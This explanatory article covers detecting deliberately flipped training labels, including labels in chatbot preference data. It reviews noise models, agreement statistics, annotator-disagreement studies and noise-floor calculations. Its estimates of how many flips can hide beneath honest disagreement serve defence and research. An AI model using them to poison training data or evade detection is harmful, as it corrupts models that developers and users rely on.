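# Telling deliberately flipped training labels from honest annotator disagreement

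## What separates a flipped label from an honest disagreement?

Supervised machine learning trains a model on items, such as images, sentences or pairs of chatbot replies, that each come with an answer. The answer is called the label, and the person (or sometimes the model) who supplies it is the annotator. Training adjusts the model's outputs to match the labels as closely as possible, so someone who can change the labels can change the model without altering the items. For example, if someone relabels enough junk mail as legitimate, a spam filter trained on it will let junk mail through.

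A flip is a label that someone has deliberately changed from the one an honest annotator gave or would have given. The share of labels flipped is the flip rate, written δ. The US standards agency NIST (2025) treats label flipping as a kind of data poisoning. An attacker may need to flip a large share of the labels to make the whole model worse, but can cause wrong answers on a few chosen inputs with only a handful of mislabelled examples.

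The first known poisoning attack, in 2006, targeted software that wrote signatures for computer worms. By 2011, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov were studying label-flipping attacks on support vector machines, a standard type of classifier. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) presented a flipping attack and a defence that relabels suspicious points.

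### Who can change a label

As datasets grew, developers automated and outsourced the work of making them. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a security gap, because no trustworthy person supervises the collection.

A hired annotator is the most obvious attacker, and at least one has admitted trying to sabotage training. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, spoke to an anonymous contractor who had worked for various AI companies and sometimes picked the worst response on purpose. At other times the contractor paid no attention and chose at random, which still matches the honest choice half the time when there are two replies. The contractor doubted that any of this made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating too.

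An insider at a data supplier, or an intruder in its systems, could reach far more labels than one contractor can. Mercor, which recruits specialists to help train models for companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, confirmed a security breach in 2026. According to Mint's *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor*, the breach was linked to an attack on LiteLLM, an open-source tool for connecting applications to AI services. The reporting concerns stolen data, not altered labels, but it shows that suppliers are targets. Someone with access to the labelling tool itself can also overwrite answers that other people gave honestly.

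These attackers differ in reach as well as intent. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, study an adversary who can change labels but cannot add items, edit existing ones or interfere with the training code. They distinguish write access, the share of the data whose labels the attacker can reach, from the local budget, the share of those labels the attacker may change. Their product is the largest possible flip rate. An annotator who handles 10% of the data and flips half of those labels produces the same flip rate (δ = 5%) as an intruder who can reach everything and flips one label in twenty, but the annotator's flips are all in one person's record.

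### One item, three routes to the same label

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates ambiguity with the sentence "There is a bird in a cage that can talk". Suppose annotators are asked whether the sentence describes a talking bird, and most answer yes but one answers no.

The annotator may have made an honest error, either by skimming the sentence and missing its last three words or by clicking the wrong button. She may have read it carefully and taken "that can talk" to describe the cage, which the grammar allows, so that her answer is an honest difference of interpretation. Or she may have read it as everyone else did, known that the answer was yes, and entered "no" to damage the model, which would make the label a deliberate flip. The database records the same item number, annotator and "no" in all three cases.

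Researchers have a settled vocabulary for the honest cases. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) defines annotation errors as labels given for invalid reasons, such as a misunderstood instruction or an accident, and human label variation as different labels that are all valid. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) points out that both can be present at once. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two preference datasets that attributes fewer than a quarter of the disagreements to pure error.

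Error and interpretation have a lot in common for someone looking for flips, so one term covers both here. An honest deviation is an honest annotator's label that differs from the reference label. The reference label is the one that annotators' labels are compared to, usually a consensus or an expert's answer. The probability of an honest deviation is the honest deviation rate, written e, or e(x) when it depends on the item x. The reference label isn't necessarily true, so an annotator can deviate from it without being wrong, as the one who pictured a talking cage did.

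Chew and colleagues offer a way to take honest deviation apart. In the version of their model that assumes one true answer per item, the recorded label is a sum:

Y = μ + β + ρ + σ

Here μ is the true label, and β is the difficulty of the item. ρ is a stable tendency of the annotator. For example, someone without medical knowledge might always reject the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of fractures. σ is momentary noise, as when a tired annotator places Venus correctly once and wrongly the next time. Repeated measurements separate these parts, but distinguishing a slip from a settled view requires asking the same person the same question again.

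That sum has no separate term for deliberate flips. A saboteur who always pushes in one direction will look like an annotator with a strong ρ, and Chew and colleagues expect honest people with ideological biases to favour one label consistently too. A saboteur who flips labels only now and then will increase the apparent σ. The decomposition can therefore show that an annotator is unusual, but concluding that the annotator is malicious requires a further assumption about how honest people behave.

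A single label can be a little more informative on an ordered scale, such as a toxicity rating from one to five. Honest boundary disputes there mostly produce neighbouring ratings, so a one where everyone else gave a five deserves a second look. Even then, an annotator who misread the instructions, for instance by taking the scale upside down, could produce the same label. Many labels together provide better evidence, because they show which items the deviations fall on, who made them, and which way they point. Similar advice ("Judge the overall pattern, not one clue") appears in internal documents that Cox obtained, which address people checking whether OpenAI's contractors secretly use AI.

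### Noise models and poisoning

Describing patterns of wrong labels exactly requires a model of how those labels arise. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) surveys the standard models for tasks with two possible labels. Each item x has a correct label, and when people do the labelling, the reference label has to stand in for it. As each labelled item is produced, a coin is tossed, and heads exposes the label to corruption. The models differ in how likely the coin is to land heads and in what happens to the label when it does.

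Under random classification noise, every item gets the same coin, which lands heads with probability η below one half. Heads makes the label wrong. This is the mildest case, and a short calculation shows why. Let R be the true error rate of some candidate classifier. It disagrees with a noisy label either because the label is right and the classifier is wrong, with probability (1 − η)R, or because the label is wrong and the classifier is right, with probability η(1 − R). The sum is

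η + (1 − 2η)R

which rises with R. A better classifier therefore still disagrees less with the noisy labels, on average, and picking the candidate with the fewest disagreements still works. The noise only shrinks the gaps between candidates. To see through it, the learner needs more data, and in the bound that Diochnos gives, the number of labels grows with 1/(1 − 2η)². A noise rate of 25% multiplies it by 4, and 40% by 25.

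Under Massart noise, each item x has its own probability η(x) of getting the wrong label. This rate may be high for the talking bird and close to zero for a plainer sentence, but it must stay below a fixed bound that is less than one half. This is a more believable picture of honest annotators, since people do find some items harder than others. However, the bound rules out the hardest items, where opinion splits almost evenly and the rate is close to one half. Tsybakov noise, a looser model, lets rates approach one half provided that such items are rare enough.

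Malicious classification noise involves an adversary. The coin is again the same for every item, but heads now lets the adversary choose whether to flip the label, and that choice may depend on everything that came before. For a learner with enough data and an upper bound on η, this is not much worse than random noise. Diochnos shows that choosing the classifier with the fewest disagreements still succeeds at any rate below one half. The adversary cannot choose where the coin lands heads, so in any sizeable region of the data most labels are beyond its reach, and these correct labels outnumber any it flips.

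Poisoning removes that protection because a poisoner chooses which labels to change, up to a limit fixed in advance. Older work on "nasty" noise gives the adversary the same choice, so Diochnos counts such noise as poisoning even when the adversary can change only labels.

| Model | What exposes a label | What happens to an exposed label | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random classification noise | A coin, the same for every item | It becomes wrong | η below 1/2 |
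| Massart noise | A coin that varies by item | It becomes wrong | Every η(x) below a bound under 1/2 |
| Malicious classification noise | A coin, the same for every item | The adversary flips it or leaves it | η below 1/2 |
| Poisoning by flips | The attacker's choice | The attacker flips it | A budget fixed in advance |

Diochnos gives an example that shows how much the choice of labels matters. A classifier looks only at how many of an item's yes-or-no features are "yes". It treats items with the same count as one group and learns a single label for each group by majority vote. The attacker selects groups that together hold slightly more than 10% of all items and flips slightly more than half of the labels in each, which amounts to a little over 5% of all labels. The majority in every selected group is now wrong, so the trained classifier gets at least 10% of items wrong. If the same number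 of flips were scattered at random over all the groups, then with enough data the majority in every group would stay correct and the classifier would learn the right rule.

Diochnos starts from clean labels. Suppose instead that honest annotators already deviate on 20% of the labels in a selected group. The attacker then has to flip only a little over 30% of the group's labels, all of them correct ones, to make most of the group's labels wrong. Honest disagreement helps hide the attacker's flips, and in this case it also reduces the number of flips needed.

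Real attackers fit these models only roughly. A contractor who works through a randomly assigned queue is close to the malicious classification noise model, because the items are random but the contractor chooses which labels to flip. An insider who can search the whole database is a poisoner. But motive doesn't determine the type of noise. A saboteur who flips every label in the dataset with equal probability generates random classification noise, just as a careless but honest workforce might, and an attacker who copies the pattern of honest disagreement closely enough can be impossible to identify.

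### Three questions for a detector

Detecting flips can mean determining whether anyone has attacked a dataset, whether a particular annotator is malicious, or whether a particular label was flipped. These questions differ greatly in difficulty.

An invented example shows how far apart the answers can be. Suppose 100 annotators each label 1,000 items, and each honest annotator independently deviates from the reference on 20% of them. Five of the annotators are saboteurs, who each make the usual 200 honest deviations and also flip 200 labels that would have agreed with the reference, so δ is 1%.

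An honest dataset of this size would contain about 20,000 deviations, with a standard deviation of roughly 126. This one contains about 21,000. If the analyst knows the honest rate, an excess of nearly eight standard deviations shows that something is wrong with the dataset. The saboteurs also stand out, with about 400 deviations each compared with about 200 for their colleagues. But a deviating label picked at random from the whole dataset has only a 1,000 in 21,000 chance, or just under 5%, of being a flip. Even among a saboteur's deviations, the chance is only one half. Real annotators do not all share one honest rate, so it would be less certain than it is here that something is wrong with the dataset and who the saboteurs are.

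How well an analyst can separate flipped labels from honest disagreement depends partly on the data available. With one label per item, the analyst can't see disagreement between annotators and can only compare the label with a prediction from the item's content, perhaps by a model trained on the rest of the data. This situation is common. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* notes that major public preference datasets have either a single annotator per item or a single aggregated answer. Several labels per item show disagreement directly, and annotator identities let the analyst compile each person's record. A trusted sample, whose labels the attacker could not have reached, provides a baseline. Paudice and colleagues assumed that a defender could curate a small one before deployment. Without such a sample, the analyst has to estimate the honest rate from data that may already include the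 flips.

### Scoring the answers

A false positive is something honest that a detector marks as an attack. If it is a label or an annotator, the false positive is a false accusation. The false positive rate is the share of honest cases that the detector marks, recall is the share of real flips that it marks, and precision is the share of marked labels that are flips. Precision can be very low even when recall and the false positive rate look good. In the invented dataset, a detector with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate catches 900 of the 1,000 flips but also marks 4,950 of the 99,000 honest labels, so its precision is about 15%.

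Most detectors give each label a suspicion score and leave the cut-off to the user, so researchers also grade the whole ranking. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen flip scores higher than a randomly chosen honest label, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is the average precision as the cut-off loosens and recall rises from 0 to 1. Random scoring gives an AUPRC of roughly the flip rate, which here is 0.01.

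Unlike AUROC, AUPRC depends on how rare flips are. If the detector above outputs only "suspicious" or "not suspicious", its AUROC is 0.925 and its AUPRC is about 0.14.

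## How often do honest annotators disagree, and on what?

Each honest annotator in the invented dataset above deviated from the reference on 20% of items. Real datasets don't include this rate, but if at least two people labelled the same items, an analyst can try to estimate it from how often they gave the same answer.

### Agreement and kappa

The agreement rate, written a, is the chance that two annotators give the same item the same label. To measure it, divide the number of items on which they match by the number that both of them labelled. Suppose Ann and Ben each sort the same 200 comments into toxic and harmless:

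| | Ben: toxic | Ben: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: toxic** | 75 | 25 |
| **Ann: harmless** | 25 | 75 |

They match on 150 comments, so a is 75%. That sounds respectable, but two people tossing coins would match on half of the comments. Cohen's kappa, the best-known correction for luck, is

κ = (a − c) / (1 − c)

where c is the agreement that chance alone would produce, given how often each annotator uses each label. Ann and Ben both answer "toxic" half the time, so c is 0.5 and κ is 0.5. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and luck alone gives 0.

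Now suppose that toxic comments are rare, and that the four counts, in the same order, are 5, 25, 25 and 145. Ann and Ben still match on 150 comments. But each now labels only 15% of comments "toxic", so they would match on 74.5% by chance, and κ drops to about 0.02. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, warns that raw agreement can overstate reliability in this way when the classes are unbalanced. Ben shares only 5 of Ann's 30 "toxic" labels, so comparing her labels with his would be unlikely to expose a saboteur who changed one of those 30 to "harmless".

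### From agreement to a deviation rate

Agreement compares annotators with each other, whereas the honest deviation rate, e, compares them with the reference label. Getting from one to the other takes some assumptions. Let there be two balanced classes, and let every annotator deviate with the same probability e on every item, independently of the others. Two annotators then match if both give the reference label, which has probability (1 − e)², or if both deviate, which has probability e². (With only two labels to choose from, two people who deviate must land on the same one.) So

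a = (1 − e)² + e²

Multiplying out gives 2e² − 2e + 1 − a = 0, a quadratic whose solutions are (1 ± √(2a − 1))/2. The two solutions add up to one, because agreement alone can't distinguish a pair who are usually right from a pair who are usually wrong. If annotators match the reference more often than not, the smaller solution is the one to use:

e = (1 − √(2a − 1)) / 2

An agreement rate of 90% gives a deviation rate of about 5%, 75% gives 15%, and 60% gives 28%. Below 50% the formula has no solution, so at least one of the assumptions is false. With balanced classes, κ equals 2a − 1, so someone who knows only kappa can substitute it for 2a − 1 under the square root. In *When Annotators Disagree*, Bucarelli, Purificato and colleagues extend this idea by using agreement statistics to estimate the distribution of label noise for training.

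### Three ways to reach 75%

Assuming that deviations are spread evenly over items and annotators is a problem, because an agreement rate of 75% can come from at least three different situations.

- **Uniform error.** Every annotator deviates at random on 14.6% of items, as the formula says.
- **Coin-toss items.** Half of the items are clear, and everyone labels them alike. On the other half, everyone in effect tosses a coin. Agreement is ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 75%.
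- **A dissenting bloc.** On every item, 14.6% of annotators take the opposite view to everyone else. Two annotators match if both are in the bloc or both are outside it, and 0.146² + 0.854² is again 75%.

With balanced classes, kappa is 0.5 in all three. More labels per item, or a look at each person's record, would separate them:

| | Ten random annotators all agree | Share of labels on which an annotator deviates | Same annotator, same item, asked twice |
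|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform error | On 21% of items | 15% | Matches 75% of the time |
| Coin-toss items | On 50% of items | 25% | Always matches on clear items, half the time on the rest |
| Dissenting bloc | On 21% of items | 0% outside the bloc, 100% inside | Always matches |

When honest error is uniform, a deviation on one item is no more suspicious than a deviation on another, so a single flip can't be told apart from an honest error. But honest annotators all deviate on around 15% of items, so a saboteur who deviates twice as often stands out, as in the invented dataset.

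If honest disagreement all comes from coin-toss items, which annotators answer at random, then no honest annotator deviates on a clear item, and even one deviation there deserves an investigation. A flip on a coin-toss item replaces one random answer with another, so no statistical test on the labels can find it. The analyst's main task is therefore to work out which items are clear.

The dissenting bloc is the worst case for honest annotators because they can look like saboteurs. As the second column of the table shows, the bloc can't be distinguished from uniform error by examining only the items. Examining the annotators reveals a group that deviates together, as a team of saboteurs would, although its members may just have understood the question differently. A real saboteur who flips every label would look like another member of the group.

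Even the average deviation rate differs, at 25% with coin-toss items and 15% in the other two cases. On an item with deviation rate e(x), two annotators disagree with probability 2e(x)(1 − e(x)), so each deviation produces less disagreement when e(x) is close to one half. If the reference is always the label that most honest annotators would choose, an agreement rate of 75% is compatible with any average deviation rate from 14.6%, which is the value the conversion formula gives, to 25%.

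*From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* (Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, 2009) analyzes the case where annotators agree on easy items and label hard ones by coin toss. In this model, kappa estimates the share of items that are easy. If two annotators match on 900 of 1,000 items and kappa is 0.8, then about 800 items are easy and about 100 of the matches are chance agreements on hard items. At 95% confidence, the number of chance agreements could be as high as 125.

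Adding annotators changes this a lot. In another of their examples, five annotators agree unanimously on 660 of 1,000 items, but kappa is only about 0.64, which many researchers would call too low. Five people guessing at random between two labels would all agree only once in 16 tries, so with 95% confidence, no more than 5% of those 660 items were labeled by guessing. A dataset can therefore have low overall agreement and still contain many items on which a flipped label would stand out. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman admit that the model is a simplification, since difficulty comes in degrees and real annotators also make mistakes on easy items.

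Whether disagreement is random or patterned also affects how it harms a model. Random noise mostly means that the learner needs more data, but Reidsma and Carletta found in *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008) that a model can learn any pattern in the disagreement along with the real patterns in the data.

### Pictures and sentences

Published disagreement figures are easy to misread because the share of items with some disagreement grows with the number of annotators. If each annotator departs from the reference label on a random 5% of items, two annotators will both give that label on about 90% of items, but 51 annotators will all give it on only about 7%.

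That example is close to a real dataset. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, collected 511,400 judgments on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, has about 51 labels per image, and a label picked from it at random is wrong about 5% of the time. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, report that annotators were unanimous on 35.7% of the images. That is about five times the share we would expect if the wrong labels were spread evenly across images, so they must be concentrated in some images, with almost none in many others.

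When honest annotators deviate, they also tend to choose particular labels. Singh and Pakrashi found that the second most popular answer was usually a similar class, as when people confused deer with horses or cats with dogs. In FER+, a dataset of faces labelled by emotion, some annotators marked sad or contemptuous faces as "neutral". A "dog" label on a blurry cat is therefore weak evidence of tampering, but a "truck" label would be harder to explain as honest disagreement.

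Singh and Pakrashi tested eight image classifiers and found only weak to moderate correlations, from 0.24 to 0.55, between a single model's uncertainty and human disagreement. Combining the eight models helped only a little. A stronger correlation would let an analyst with one label per item use a model's uncertainty to estimate e(x).

How annotators work affects their error rate as much as what they label. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid workers to label the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, collecting three labels per image. About 18% of the individual labels in the resulting dataset, CIFAR-10N, were wrong, more than three times the rate in CIFAR-10H, although the images are of the same kind. All three workers agreed on 60% of images.

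Peterson and colleagues set no time limit, gave everyone the same number of images and removed people who failed checks on obvious pictures. Wei and colleagues allowed two minutes for ten images, paid bonuses to people who labelled more, and blocked only those whose answers followed a fixed or regular pattern. An honest deviation rate measured in one labelling project can therefore be badly wrong for another, even when the task has the same name.

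In CIFAR-10N, too, some items were much harder than others. Workers mixed up trucks and automobiles in roughly 25% to 30% of cases, far more often than they mixed up other classes. Wei and colleagues also compared groups of similar-looking images within each class and showed that mistakes depended on the image as well as on its class.

Annotators can disagree more about sentences. In natural language inference, they read a premise and decide whether a second statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) introduced ChaosNLI, a collection of 100 new labels for each of 4,645 items from existing datasets. In one item, the premise describes a person gliding with a huge parachute at sunrise, and the statement is that the person "is falling to safety with the parachute".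 Fifty annotators chose "definitely correct" and fifty chose "neither".

Sometimes the reference label turned out to be the minority view when more people annotated the item. For an item about a woman on a bench wearing headphones, three of the five original annotators concluded that she was listening to music, but 93 of 100 new annotators said that the premise did not settle the matter. The other two original annotators had given that same answer and would have been counted as deviating from the consensus. Re-labelling changed the majority label for 25% of the re-labelled items from one source dataset and 32% from another. These rates are not typical, because Nie and colleagues deliberately chose items on which only three of the original five annotators agreed. They also re-labelled all of a third set, which originally had one label per item, and the label changed in 11% of cases. Most items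 in that set were either very certain or very uncertain, which is close to the coin-toss structure.

Carelessness can't explain much of this disagreement. Nie and colleagues tested every worker on items with near-unanimous answers, both before and during the job, and blocked those who scored below 75%. The remaining workers were around 92% accurate on those items, so a deviation rate of zero on clear items is unrealistic even for carefully screened annotators.

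### Which reply is better?

Chatbot developers often ask annotators to compare two replies to the same request, then train models on the preferences. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied two such datasets that kept each annotator's answers. In MultiPref, four annotators judged each of about 10,000 pairs of replies. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each reply in about 12,000 pairs on a scale of 1 to 5, and the difference between the scores served as the preference.

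Zhang and colleagues called a pair of replies diverging if annotators disagreed about which was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. By that definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. Weighted kappa, an agreement measure that gives partial credit for answers close together on an ordered scale, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

The conversion formula doesn't apply to these numbers, because the kappas describe a graded scale and the 39% is the share of pairs on which at least two of the four annotators clashed. As a rough comparison, if four annotators choosing between two replies each deviated independently 12% of the time, they would fail to be unanimous on about 40% of pairs, although any two annotators would agree 79% of the time.

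Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the reasons for disagreement into ten categories. A pair could have more than one reason.

| Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Request open to different readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, especially in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
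| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on grounds of safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal on grounds of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One reply refuses and the other complies | 5% | 4% |
| Both replies refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Mistakes in a reply | 14% | 24% |

The last row covers chatbot mistakes, which annotators may miss or take more or less seriously. Most of the other causes are matters of taste. For example, one person asking whether a gold or silver necklace makes the better gift will want 356 words of advice, and another will prefer 53. Each person's tastes probably stay the same from item to item, which would make preference data look more like overlapping blocs of annotators than uniform error.

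Zhang and colleagues note that the original public release of HelpSteer2 leaves out the samples with high disagreement, so an honest deviation rate measured on it would be too low. A detector calibrated on that release would wrongly flag honest annotators when applied to data with the full range of disagreement.

### Hard items or unusual people?

VariErr is one of the few datasets that make it possible to separate how much items and annotators each contribute to disagreement. In *VARIERR NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators each labeled the same 500 items from ChaosNLI and wrote a sentence explaining every label. At least a month later, the same four people judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense, without seeing who had written it.

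In the second round, the four annotators rejected about 11% of their own earlier judgments. In one item, the premise is that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the second statement is that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator had marked the second statement as following from the premise, with the explanation "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper". All four annotators later rejected that judgment, including the one who had made it.

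Removing labels that annotators rejected when reviewing their own work raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa that can handle several annotators. Keeping only labels that most of the other annotators accepted raised it to 0.69. Much of the disagreement was therefore error that people could recognise later, but plenty remained after the review.

Chew and colleagues applied their split into item, annotator and occasion to VariErr twice, with two definitions of truth.

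In the first analysis, the true label is the one whose explanations won the most approval from the group, and any other label is a deviation. The model uses the log-odds of deviating, which is the logarithm of the probability of deviating divided by the probability of not deviating. On this scale, the standard deviation was 0.74 across items, 0.30 across annotators and 0.22 across "trials". Deviation therefore depended much more on the item than on the annotator.

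Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of a deviation that unambiguous items had. In the fitted model, a typical annotator deviates on about 6% of unambiguous items and about 35% of ambiguous ones. However, Chew and colleagues counted an item as ambiguous if annotators had accepted more than one label for it. Ambiguity and deviation were therefore measured from the same annotations, so the ratio describes where deviations occur but doesn't offer a way to predict them. Sentence length, shared words and other features of the text predicted almost nothing once ambiguity was in the model. This is a problem for an analyst who has only one label per item and so can't identify ambiguous items this way.

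The 0.22 estimate for occasions can't measure how much people waver from one day to the next, because nobody labelled the items again on another day. The two "trials" are two ways of scoring the same label, one of which also depends on whether the explanation made sense.

In the second analysis, annotators judge their own work, and a label counts as a deviation only if the annotator who gave it later rejected the explanation. This reverses the earlier pattern, with the standard deviation for annotators rising to 1.19 and the one for items falling to 0.05. The odds of deviation for ambiguous items are about two-thirds of those for other items.

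The two analyses differ because they count different events. When an item has two sensible readings, anyone who chooses the less popular one deviates from the consensus, so such items collect deviations regardless of who labels them. But those annotators will usually stand by their labels later, so the self-judged analysis doesn't count these differences of interpretation as errors. It measures how often people find fault with their own earlier work, which depends on how careful they were in the first round and how strict they were in the second.

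Differences in strictness probably account for most of the disagreement. When Chew and colleagues analysed everyone's judgments of everyone's labels, the standard deviation was 1.08 for the person judging and only 0.13 for the person who had written the label. The four annotators varied far more in how easily they were convinced than in how well they convinced others. Chew and colleagues took their results to suggest that stable personal differences matter more than item difficulty in this task. That conclusion needs testing elsewhere, because the study had only four people judging one kind of item.

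Someone looking for flips has little choice but to judge labels against some form of consensus or a trusted expert's judgment, because a saboteur who is asked to review their own flipped label can approve it. On VariErr, deviations from consensus depended mainly on the item.

### The same person, asked again

*Consistency is Key* (2023) combines agreement between annotators with a repeat test, in which the same person answers the same question twice. If people disagree with each other but repeat their own answers, the question is probably subjective. If they also contradict themselves, the question is more likely ambiguous or difficult. An annotator who occasionally flips labels on purpose would also look inconsistent, so it helps to know how consistent honest annotators are.

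Annotators are sometimes inconsistent with themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for cases where one annotator had scored very similar material more than once, on scales of about 100 points, and counted a gap of 15 points or more as an inconsistency. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot replies, 136 of 683 such pairs (20%) were inconsistent. One annotator gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions to the same exchange, in which a user said "Hello" and the chatbot replied with a standard friendly greeting.

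In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, the raw figure was 36%. That is too high, because some of the matched requests did differ in how harmful they were. On the pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues judged equivalent, ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of comparisons and by more than 30 in 17%. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a request for much the same thing in different technical language.

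Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention doesn't explain the inconsistency, because it persisted among people who passed attention checks and varied with wording and subject. They think many annotators have no settled opinion to report, or form one on the spot. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't avoid the problem by hiring different kinds of people.

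Less consistent annotators in PluriHarms were also more lenient. The less consistent half rated requests about 13 points less harmful on average, and removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests. An attacker who wanted a model to tolerate dangerous requests would also label them as less harmful, so a detector that flags lenient, inconsistent annotators would flag many honest ones too.

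### Were the annotators honest?

All of these studies either treat the disagreement they measure as honest or have no sure way to remove the part that isn't, so any deliberate flips already in the data become part of the baseline. Suppose honest annotators deviate on 10% of items, which gives an agreement rate of 82%. If flips, spread evenly over items and annotators, raise the total deviation rate to 14.6%, agreement falls to 75%. The conversion formula then gives 14.6%, and an analyst who takes that for the honest rate will find no excess.

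CIFAR-10N may be a real example. Wei and colleagues divided the images at random into ten batches of 5,000. In Batch 3, between 23% and 28% of labels were wrong, compared with 13% to 15% in Batches 4 and 5, and the three workers labeling each image all agreed on only 40% of images instead of about 70%. Randomly dividing that many images is very unlikely to produce such a gap, so the workers are the more likely cause. Wei and colleagues suspect that more people were maliciously submitting poor labels in Batch 3, though tired or hurried workers could have had the same effect. Leaving the batch out lowers the overall error rate from 17.7% to 16.8%, a difference about as large as the saboteurs' entire contribution to the invented dataset.

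## How many flips can hide beneath honest disagreement?

Honest annotators sometimes deviate from the reference label, and the number of deviations varies around the expected count, so a small number of deliberate flips can be indistinguishable from ordinary variation. The noise floor is the smallest flip rate that a given test, on a given amount of data, can distinguish from honest deviation at stated error rates.

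The noise-floor figures below are original calculations from textbook statistics, and they depend on these assumptions: there are two classes, every honest label deviates with the same probability e, labels are independent of one another, and the analyst knows e exactly. Real datasets break all of these except perhaps the first, and most of the resulting error comes from not knowing e exactly.

### Blind and directed flips

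Suppose a saboteur reads each item, forms an honest opinion and sometimes enters the opposite. These are blind flips, because the saboteur makes them without regard to whether the honest label already deviated from the reference. Most of them turn an agreeing label into a deviation. But some of the saboteur's honest opinions would have deviated anyway, and reversing one of those brings it back into line. If e is 25%, then 100 blind flips create about 75 deviations and remove about 25, a net gain of 50. On average, each blind flip adds (1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e deviations, so a flip rate of δ raises the deviation rate from e to

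e + δ(1 − 2e)

A directed flip always turns an agreeing label into a deviating one. An intruder in the finished database could make such flips, since the consensus is visible there. Each one adds a whole deviation, and the rate rises to

e + δ

The factor 1 − 2e is the fraction of a blind attack that shows up in the deviation rate. It is 0.9 when e is 5% and 0.5 when e is 25%. At 50% it is zero, because reversing a fair coin toss gives another fair coin toss. The same factor appears in the Diochnos formula for random noise given earlier.

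With more than two classes, flipping a label that already differs from the reference usually produces another wrong label instead of restoring the reference, so blind flips are easier to see. If there are ten classes and each flip picks one of the other nine at random, the factor at e = 25% is 0.72, compared with 0.5 for two classes.

### The whole dataset

To test a dataset for flips, an analyst can count the deviations and raise the alarm if there are too many. The test needs two error rates. Here the chance of a false alarm on honest data is 5%, and the chance of catching a real attack, called the power, is 90%. NIST's *Sample sizes required* gives the number of labels needed:

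N = [ (z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

Here p₀ is the deviation rate without flips and p₁ is the rate with them. For these error rates, z₁ is 1.645 and z₂ is 1.282, which are distances on the normal curve measured in standard deviations. NIST's example is a product line whose defect rate doubles from 10% to 20%, and about 102 items are enough to detect that. A flip rate of 1% is a far smaller change:

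| Honest deviation rate | Labels needed to find 1% blind flips | Labels needed to find 1% directed flips |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,400 | 4,400 |
| 15% | 23,000 | 11,000 |
| 25% | 65,000 | 16,000 |
| 40% | 514,000 | 21,000 |

Raising e from 5% to 25% multiplies the requirement for blind flips by 12. A factor of nearly four arises because labels vary more when deviations are common. The rest comes from the factor 1 − 2e, which is squared in the formula. That factor does not apply to directed flips, so their requirement grows much more slowly.

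For small flip rates, rearranging the formula gives the noise floor for blind flips directly:

δ ≈ 2.93 × √(e(1 − e)/N) / (1 − 2e)

For directed flips, the formula omits the division by 1 − 2e. Halving the floor takes four times as many labels. In the invented dataset from the first section, with 100,000 labels and e = 20%, the floor is about 0.4% for directed flips and 0.6% for blind ones. The saboteurs in that dataset made directed flips at a rate of 1%, which is why their sabotage was so easy to detect in the dataset as a whole.

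Labels from one person are not fully independent, since some honest people deviate more than others. Suppose 200 annotators label 500 items each, and their rates of honest deviation are spread around 25% with a standard deviation of five percentage points. If the analyst knows only the average for the population they came from, the floor for blind flips rises from 0.8% to about 2.2%, because the average of any particular 200 people differs from the population average by chance. More labels from the same people wouldn't remove that difference, so even with unlimited labels the floor would still be about 2.1%.

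### When the honest rate is uncertain

Suppose the analyst knows only that e lies between 24% and 26%, and finds a deviation rate of 26% in an enormous dataset. If e is 26%, all the annotators could be honest. If e is 25%, blind flips at a rate of 2% could account for the difference, and if e is 24%, the flip rate could be nearly 4%. All three cases produce the same deviation rate, no matter how many labels the analyst collects.

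In general, if we can't rule out an honest rate as much as u above the true rate e, blind flips can go undetected up to a rate of u/(1 − 2e), and directed flips up to a rate of u. If u is one percentage point, up to 2% of labels can be blindly flipped without detection when e is 25%, but only about 1.1% when e is 5%.

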